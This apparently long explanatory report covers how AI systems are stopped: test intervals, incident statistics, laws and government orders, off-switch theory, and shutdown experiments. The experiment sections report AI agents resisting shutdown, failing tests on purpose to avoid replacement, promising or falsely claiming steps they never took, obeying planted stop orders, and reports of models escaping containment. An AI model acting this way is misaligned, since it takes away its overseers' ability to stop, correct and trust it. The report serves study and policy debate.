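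To stop a running AI system, officials would first have to find the building that houses it. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. If private firms didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Even after the utility disconnected the building, the system could keep running on backup power. In two recent events, data centers kept running after losing their grid connection.

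These are good reasons not to rely on the utility, but weaker reasons to doubt that a data center can be shut down, because a cooperative operator can switch off its own generators. Colgan and colleagues also acknowledge that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

### How often a stop fails when someone needs it

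A stop mechanism spends most of its life unused, so it can break without anyone noticing. Safety engineers estimate the chance that it will fail when called on as

λT/2,

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests. If a failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. With one hidden failure every ten years, λ is 0.1 per year. Yearly tests give 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%, and monthly tests give 0.1 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.4%.

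The formula assumes that λT is small, that each test finds every hidden failure and that engineers repair failures immediately. The second assumption is often wrong. Suppose a monthly test checks that the halt button sends a signal, but not that the agent's key stops working. If this test finds 70% of failures and a full test every five years finds the rest, the chance of failure is about 0.3% + 7.5%, or 7.8%, which is higher than with one full test a year.

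Unlike a valve, which corrodes gradually, a software stop can also break overnight because of an update. If a company makes 50 updates a year and each has a 0.5% chance of disabling the stop, a stop tested only once a year will be broken about 12% of the time. Testing after each update, before the agent resumes work, removes nearly all of that risk.

The company can run a full test on the cloud account by starting a harmless agent with a real key, ordering a stop and checking that the key no longer works. It should time the test from the first alert, because the slowest stages come before the order.

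### What has stopped harmful AI so far

Perez studied 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, no one stopped the system.

Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 of the 241 stops. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. One of the company withdrawals came in 2016, when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day because it was posting racist messages.

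Perez also asked what could have ended the harm in the 972 cases where no stop was used. In 340, a stop was available, but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology didn't exist or nobody had the legal authority to require its use. Whether the technology or the authority was missing depended heavily on how autonomous the system was.

| System | Incidents | Share stopped | Missing authority | Missing technology |
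|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

When ordinary software kept running despite known problems, it was usually because no one had the authority to stop it. American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, even though researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution was responsible for suspending it. Agentic systems usually lacked the technology needed for a timely stop. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer, and its sensors could not recognize the danger in time.

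If this pattern holds for today's AI agents, giving officials the power to order a stop won't help much unless somebody has built a mechanism for stopping the system. But there is little evidence about such agents. Perez counts self-driving cars and robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology involved software agents.

The classifications are also uncertain. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. The models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. They agreed even less about autonomy. Perez then rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

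Some of the categories are debatable. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, although reliable screening for such content isn't technically feasible either. Counting them as missing technology would shrink the legal gap considerably. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots days after one hit a child.

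Finally, the database contains reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a harm that somebody prevented. The 80% figure therefore applies to publicized failures, and the rate for all AI systems that start to go wrong could be much lower.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government stopped a major AI service in June 2026 without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Unlike Mythos 5, it had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

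On June 12 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no way to separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards, but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. After training a classifier to block the method, Anthropic restored access in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

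The order shows that government can act within hours when one company controls access to a model and cooperates. It also shows that a stop can affect far more people than intended. The directive targeted foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic had never built a way to cut off only them. It is harder to judge whether the stop was justified, because the directive is unpublished.

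In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but under protest. The arrangement was based on voluntary agreements.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI has also paused work several times, but only parts of it. On August 7, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, but development continued in isolated environments.

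Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The September pause, after another model escaped containment, was broader, covering all training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

OpenAI decided when each of these pauses began and what it covered. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Such a request has no legal force. Outsiders may not know about a pause at the time. Perez notes that Anthropic disclosed only in August that it had rolled back some training in February and frozen part of its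 training setup in April.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a running research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is fast enough for many purposes, but an agent that issues two commands a second could still issue 70 more. Because the system acts on the model's output, a script that the agent started earlier might keep copying files unless something else stops it. The 35 seconds also don't include the time needed to detect the problem and decide to halt the job. If responders use their full 30 minutes first, the halt accounts for about 2% of the time between the alert and the stop.

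OpenAI therefore has more to gain from speeding up the decision. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans stricter responses to more severe problems. It eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Automation would remove the 30-minute wait, but a false alarm could stop valuable work before anyone had checked the alarm.

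OpenAI described these plans in a letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, available through Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar called the reply insufficient, mainly because OpenAI hadn't released the logs of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic didn't release its logs either, and it didn't answer his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year.

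### What the law provides

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover an AI system while it is running. The other four cover a service or its use.

| Provision | Who may stop or order a stop | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | A high-risk system in operation |
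| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A general-purpose model's availability in the EU |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | A service that threatens imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A system involved in a serious incident |
| H.R. 9917 (US bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Outputs, access, a pattern of use or a whole system |

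Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. The provider must build this control, and the company using the system must assign someone to oversee the system. No public authority may operate the control. Under Article 26, a company must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the company largely makes that judgment itself.

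Article 93 has allowed the Commission, since August 2, 2026, to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose models underlying these systems. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power concerns a model's availability on the EU market, so it is better suited to keeping an unsafe model off the market than to stopping an agent that is already attacking a hospital.

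The United States has no comparable law. California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez points out that neither state gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt the model.

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create such a federal power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026. It would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model's outputs, end access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its operating data. The bill doesn't cover servers, chips or power supplies, and it doesn't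 set a sequence for the measures. It went to a House subcommittee and hadn't become law by October, when Perez published his study.

Other American proposals followed, including Senate bill S. 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean. On September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch, which is an earlier step than giving an official the power to use one. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the order and the bills as proposals.

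The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, including bans on specified activities, if an event threatens serious damage and existing law isn't enough. The regulations lapse within seven days of going before Parliament unless it approves them. The UK has to decide whether this general power is enough or whether it needs a separate one for AI. An AI law could require companies to build and test a way to stop their systems before an emergency, when emergency regulations would come too late for that.

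### Should governments have the power to stop AI?

The main argument for letting governments order a shutdown is that companies may be unwilling or unable to act. A company loses money when it stops a popular service, and it may not believe that its own system is causing harm. In the example from Colgan and colleagues, the firm running the agent sees only false logs, and the developer has no control over the agent. Perez found in October that none of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provided for halting a model already in use.

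Governments also stop AI services without a dedicated law, as the June order showed. A statute could limit that power by requiring published reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal. Anthropic objected to the June order largely because it lacked this kind of process, so the objection is partly an argument for legislation.

Opponents can reply that officials may misuse such a power or misjudge the evidence. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals leave unclear who would order a stop, what would be shut off and when a stop would be justified. Officials also depend on companies for information. If members of Congress can't obtain an incident's logs weeks afterwards, an agency may struggle to identify within an hour what to shut off.

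A broad stop can do harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued another to the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs, though the moratorium's effect is hard to separate from the spill's. Shutting down an AI model that hospitals and banks rely on could do harm within minutes.

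Perez proposes an emergency power that addresses some of these objections. An order would have to name the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and expire soon unless officials showed that it was still necessary. The companies whose cooperation the order required would have agreed on a plan before deployment. Those limits make a government power easier to justify, and the plan makes it more likely to work. Neither solves the problem of evidence, so the agency would also need a right to see logs during an incident.

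A narrow power of this kind seems better than relying on export law, but it can't replace a company's own controls. The government's 90-minute deadline in June was fast for an official order, but an agent can delete a database in four seconds. The law can help with harms that quick only by requiring companies to install an automatic stop and test it regularly.

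## Will an AI system allow itself to be stopped?

A stop mechanism is less reliable if the agent works against it. According to an old argument, a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep running. Most current models stop when someone clearly orders them to, but in some tests they often kept going.

### Why almost any goal might favor staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument in one line: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks it into three steps:

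1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to pursue survival.
3. So they are likely to avoid being shut down.

The first step is hard to deny and doesn't assume a survival instinct. If the cloud agent's goal is to keep the website up, being switched off would hinder that goal, because the agent could no longer restart a crashed server.

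The second step is much weaker, because an agent can have several goals. Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a person wouldn't necessarily rob a bank just because money would serve many of their goals. If the cloud agent gives more weight to following its engineers' instructions than to uptime, it will stop when they ask. The argument therefore needs a further premise about what else the agent values, and how strongly. To support fears of a catastrophe, it also has to show that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would be disastrous, although a disaster would set back many of their goals too.

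Today's models may not have goals in the sense the argument requires. The argument treats an agent as something that picks whatever action best serves a fixed aim, and Thorstad notes that this may not be a good model of AI systems. A language model's behavior can change a lot with the wording of a request, which would be unexpected if it were consistently pursuing a fixed aim. But this objection may weaken as developers train agents on long tasks and reward them for finishing.

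Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar support the second step with a theorem about training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, each function that favors shutdown then has counterparts that favor some other state the agent can keep returning to. If there are nine such states, the agent has roughly a one in ten chance of choosing shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it doesn't show that models have learned the right lesson about shutdown.

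### The off-switch game

Depending on its goal, an agent might have a reason to avoid shutdown or to accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the cloud agent is considering a database migration. It thinks the migration is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

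0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If an engineer who always judges correctly decides, the good migration goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The agent does better by leaving the off switch alone because the engineer's decision reflects information the agent lacks.

Now suppose the engineer makes the wrong decision at rate ε, whether the migration is good or bad. Deferring is worth

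0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) + 0.2 × (−20) × ε = 8 − 12ε.

Deferring is worth more than the 4 from acting at once only if ε is below one third. At ε = 1/2, the engineer's decision is no better than a coin flip, and deferring is worth 2.

In this model, false alarms give an agent more reason to avoid oversight than missed dangers do. If the engineer approves every good migration but blocks only 17% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands early in a session, deferring is still worth about 4.7. Deferring is never worse than acting as long as the engineer approves every good migration, however many bad ones get through. It becomes worse if the engineer blocks more than half of the good migrations, even if they also block every bad one.

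An agent that is certain about its goal has no incentive to defer. If it is sure that the migration is worth +10, acting yields 10 and deferring yields 10(1 − ε), where ε is the engineer's chance of error. The two are equal if the engineer is never wrong, and otherwise the agent does better by bypassing the engineer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people sometimes want a system that doesn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

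The result depends on the agent having the right kind of uncertainty, and nobody knows how to verify that a language model has it. An agent could also become more certain as it learns, whether or not it is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that some uncertainty is necessary if the human is only partly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even with a rational human, an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown when the two want the same thing but have different information. For example, the agent may have read a log showing that the migration is safe, while an engineer who hasn't seen the log would sensibly block it.

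### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error could come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. In a simplified version, the robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying a box in. It rains on half of its trips outside, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the operator only wanted to keep it dry.

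Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it ends up learning. It should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behavior, so that it doesn't look like part of the task. Whether this works depends on the learning rule.

Q-learning, a standard method, values an action by the best action that could follow it. Once the robot is outside, the best next action is to carry a box, so going outside keeps its value of 1 even if an operator forces the robot to stop half the time. Sarsa, another method, values an action by the one that actually follows. Because half of those are forced stops, worth 0, the value of going outside falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, and Sarsa needs a small change to be. The proof requires the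 robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so operators can't interrupt it every time while it is still learning.

This result is about bias in learning, and it doesn't cover an agent that already understands what an off switch does and has a reason to avoid it. It also doesn't transfer easily to language models, because developers usually train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what the model did. If an interrupted task earns no reward, such training discourages whatever led to the interruption. Developers could discard the interrupted tasks, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias.

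An agent that ignores the possibility of interruption also won't prepare for one. It might start a six-hour migration ten minutes before a scheduled shutdown. With several agents, interrupting one can also change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether an agent can be designed to shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that these requirements conflict.

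The first theorem is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 4, and expects a 50% chance of a press. Its expected value is 7 if it leaves the button alone and 9.4 if it lowers the chance of a press to 10%.

An agent with no preference between shutting down and staying on would avoid this problem, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often prefer one or the other. Suppose the agent is indifferent between shutting down and finishing a routine backup. If the backup becomes slightly more valuable, the agent prefers to stay on. A designer could make the agent insensitive to such differences, but then it would be of little use because it couldn't tell better outcomes from worse ones.

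The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later. For example, suppose an agent with ordinary discounting would gain 100 points ten steps from now by preventing a press. It would give up to about 35 points today if each step reduces the value of a future point by 10%, and up to about 90 if each step reduces it by 1%. Companies want patient agents because an impatient one wouldn't do work that only helps later, such as making backups.

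Thorstad objects that Thornley's first theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. A dog that would rather eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, but Thorstad thinks an agent that cares about people's wishes would.

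This is a good reply for agents that respect human wishes, but it assumes much of what the shutdown button was supposed to provide. Thornley wants a button that works even if developers fail to give an agent the right values. Understanding what people want is not enough either, as the replays of Mythos 5's attack in the UK AISI incident showed.

One way around the theorems is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In 2026 experiments that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The agents chose the length of a run roughly at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

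Thorstad objects that this can greatly reduce performance. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages about 50, whereas an ordinary agent would get 100. How much this matters depends on the job. A company that sets the cloud agent's running hours itself would lose little, since it doesn't want the agent to extend them.

### An agent whose first goal is to be switched off

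*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing useful work. A system too weak to reach its off switch would do the work, while one powerful enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and turn itself off.

The design uses two sandboxes, one inside the other. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would let the AI get out. The off switch is just outside it, within an outer sandbox that is as strong as engineers can make it. To guard against unrestricted internet access, for example, engineers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. Security engineers already use tripwires to detect forbidden behavior. A system usually has a reason to avoid them, but Conitzer's design gives it a reason to set them off. If the agents in the Hugging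 Face incident had worked this way, getting onto the internet might have ended the test.

The drawback is that an agent designed to prefer being off may simply shut itself down. An earlier design from 2016 gave an agent negative rewards everywhere except in a shutdown state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the result as fairly safe but not very useful, because the agent shuts down instead of working. Conitzer avoids this by putting the switch out of a weak agent's reach, but engineers then have to judge correctly which abilities are dangerous. The design fails if the AI can manipulate people before it can get out of the inner sandbox. The agent might also misbehave to get somebody to switch it off.

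Conitzer raises other problems. Training might not instill the goal, and a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks might put off its shutdown until it finished. People might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the system, which would defeat the purpose. They might also come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to switch itself off. Conitzer presents the proposal as an addition to other safeguards, and it is best seen that way because it gives no protection if the model never acquires the goal.

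### What happens when people tell models to stop

In the best-known shutdown experiment, summarized by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of math problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, still answered later problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2% or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others cut its rate to 2%.

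Thorstad points out that this was a single task in which carrying on did no harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, with the model prioritizing the unfinished task.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted an order to stop into recorded sessions of agents working on programming tasks. It tested seven models with six kinds of order at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 trials. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator.

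With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on a single set, at 11.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, if a company ordered 700 agents to stop, about two would keep running.

Some models carried on after confirming that the order was genuine. Kimi K3 was warned that it had used 95% of its budget and told to stop at once, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two sets of programming tasks, most of the models that didn't comply issued their next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

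In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates of self-preservation by asking a different question. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access or report its own fault, then stays silent while the agent acts. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome the user needed as self-preservation, whatever the agent's reason. Even a protest followed by compliance counted.

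Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents did this 26.4% of the time, and the outcome the user needed never happened in about 18% of all episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and Claude Haiku 5.5 one of the highest, at 61%, so knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting its behavior.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested in both studies, had the highest rate in SurvAIval, but in ShutdownMod it failed to comply in at most 1.1% of trials on any set of tasks when it could check the signature. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that ShutdownMod's agents received an order, while SurvAIval's agents had to decide for themselves and then carry out the decision.

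SurvAIval's scenarios were also meant to be difficult. The basic versions combined eight pressures, such as permanent deletion and a lack of review. Zhang and colleagues varied these pressures one at a time in 12 scenarios. Replacing deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. The 26.4% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Some of the behavior was fairly mild. Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the person in 43% of its cases, which can be reasonable.

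"Self-preservation" may be a misleading name for some of these cases. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. In another comparison, agents opposed cost cuts that would remove an ordinary tool at least as often as cuts that would remove the agent. But agents also deliberately failed a test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in only 5% when it would not, so some of the resistance seems to depend on what happens to the agent.

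Both studies are limited by their use of simulated tools or blocked commands, and neither can establish why a model acted as it did. ShutdownMod covers only programming, and Biyani and colleagues didn't test whether agents try to keep a stop order from being sent. Models may also recognize a test, although to outside judges, the sessions recorded from real developers looked about as much like tests as ordinary use did.

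### Obeying the wrong person

An agent that stops for anyone is also unsafe, because an attacker could use a false order to switch off an agent that guards a network. The case Perez describes, in which an agent shut down for an impostor, comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study in which twenty researchers probed agents for two weeks. The agent had earlier refused the same person, but it accepted the false identity in a new conversation, where it had no record of the earlier attempt.

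Biyani and colleagues measured the same weakness by planting a stop order in files and query results that agents read while working. The table compares the models' responses to these planted orders with their responses to real orders on the set of tasks with the most non-compliance.

| Model | Didn't comply with a real order, signature check available | Didn't comply with a real order, no check | Stopped for a planted order, no check |
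|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check orders, those that ignored the most real orders mostly resisted the planted ones, and the most obedient models were easiest to fool. Fable 5 ignored 23% of real orders but none once it could verify them, which looks more like caution than defiance. With only 32 planted orders per model, small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between 0 and 26 is too large to be chance.

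### Stopping a system without the model's consent

Most of these problems arise because the model has to decide whether to stop. A stop built into the surrounding program removes that choice, because once the program stops sending inputs, the model does nothing more, whatever its goals. Ordinary code can also check the signature on a stop order, so it doesn't matter whether the model is too suspicious or too trusting.

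Thornley similarly argues that people can shut down MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, regardless of its preferences, because it has no information about their ability to do so and no way to interfere. If an agent can interfere, its preferences partly determine whether it shuts down.

A company can lose this advantage by making the agent responsible for its own shutdown. In SurvAIval's 12 controlled scenarios, agents had to take the required step themselves, and 82% of the cases of self-preservation prevented it. When the step was already scheduled and would happen unless the agent intervened, agents objected slightly more often, but fewer than half of the cases of self-preservation prevented the step. A company should therefore have its own code revoke the cloud agent's key at a set time, rather than ask the agent to give it up.

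The advantage also disappears if the agent's permissions extend to the program that runs it. Suppose the company asks the cloud agent to maintain all its servers, including the one that hosts that program. The agent could then accidentally disable the stop during routine maintenance, even if it has no preference about staying on.

Finally, somebody still has to order the stop, and may be relying on what the agent reports. In 35% of SurvAIval's cases of self-preservation, the agent promised to take a step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken one. An engineer who read only the conversation would have seen no reason to order the stop.

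## When can a system be forced back into a safe state?

A stop can work as designed and still come too late, or leave the system in a condition that soon becomes dangerous. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, specifies exactly when a forced return to safety will succeed, based on the system's current state, the fallback that takes over and the time the switch takes. The theory works well for cars and aircraft, but only for part of what a language-model agent does.

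### Admissible and recoverable states

A system's state at a given moment is everything about it that matters for safety. For a car heading toward a wall, the state is its speed and its distance from the wall. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule, so the car is in an admissible state until it hits the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, which is still in an admissible state but can no longer avoid the crash.

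The recoverable set is narrower, containing only the states from which a given fallback can keep the system admissible from then on. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 8 m/s². From speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 8) meters to stop, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. At that speed, it is recoverable 30 m from the wall but not at 20 m.

A set of states is invariant under a controller if the system never leaves the set while that controller is running. The recoverable set is invariant under the fallback. For example, if the car starts braking at 20 m/s with 25 m left, a second later it is moving at 12 m/s with 9 m left, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop.

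The recoverable set depends on what the fallback can do. On a wet road that halves the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. A fallback that can also steer might save the car where braking alone couldn't. In control theory, the viability kernel is the largest set that any controller could keep invariant. Hobbs and colleagues explain that it is often too hard to compute for complex systems, so engineers use a smaller set. Using the smaller set is safe, but the fallback then takes over earlier than it needs to.

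Delay also shrinks the recoverable set. If the car keeps its speed for τ seconds before braking, it needs vτ + v²/16 meters.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest recoverable speed 50 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 m | 28 m/s |
| 1 second | 45 m | 21 m/s |
| 3 seconds | 85 m | 13 m/s |

The delay includes every step from detecting the problem to applying the brakes. Even an automatic system has a delay, because it checks the state only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a common solution: shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change between checks, and switch as soon as the system leaves this smaller set. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at 4 m/s², a computer that checks ten times a second has to switch to braking about 28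 m from the wall. One that checks twice a second has to switch at about 41 m.

### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues built these ideas into a design called the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module, which engineers also verify, checks the main controller's proposed action and switches to the fallback before the state can leave the recoverable set.

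The proof of safety is an induction over time steps. Suppose the system is in the recoverable set now. The decision module allows the main controller's action only if every state it could lead to by the next check is also recoverable. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the next state is still recoverable because the set is invariant under the fallback. A system that starts in the recoverable set therefore stays in it, and every state in the set is admissible.

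This proof assumes nothing about the main controller, which could be a neural network, a buggy program or a person, so developers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. The fallback doesn't have to do the main controller's job. In a car, for example, it could just brake to avoid a collision, even if that means the car doesn't reach its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the design separates capability from authority, since the main controller can propose any action but can act only while the safety conditions hold.

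The design also needs a rule for handing control back. If the main controller resumed as soon as its next action was safe, control could pass back and forth many times a second. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by keeping the fallback in charge until the state is inside the boundary by a margin equal to several steps of change. In what Hobbs and colleagues call a latched design, the fallback stays in charge until a separate condition is met, for example that a person has assessed the problem.

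A system with several hazards may need several fallbacks, and these can conflict, so someone has to decide in advance which matters most. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone. One design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may climb into the forbidden zone. Similarly, shutting down servers in the cloud account protects the budget but takes the website offline.

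### Filters, stored plans and restarts

A safety filter adjusts the main controller's action instead of replacing it. If the controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s² but the car can safely accelerate at only 1 m/s², the filter reduces the command to 1 m/s².

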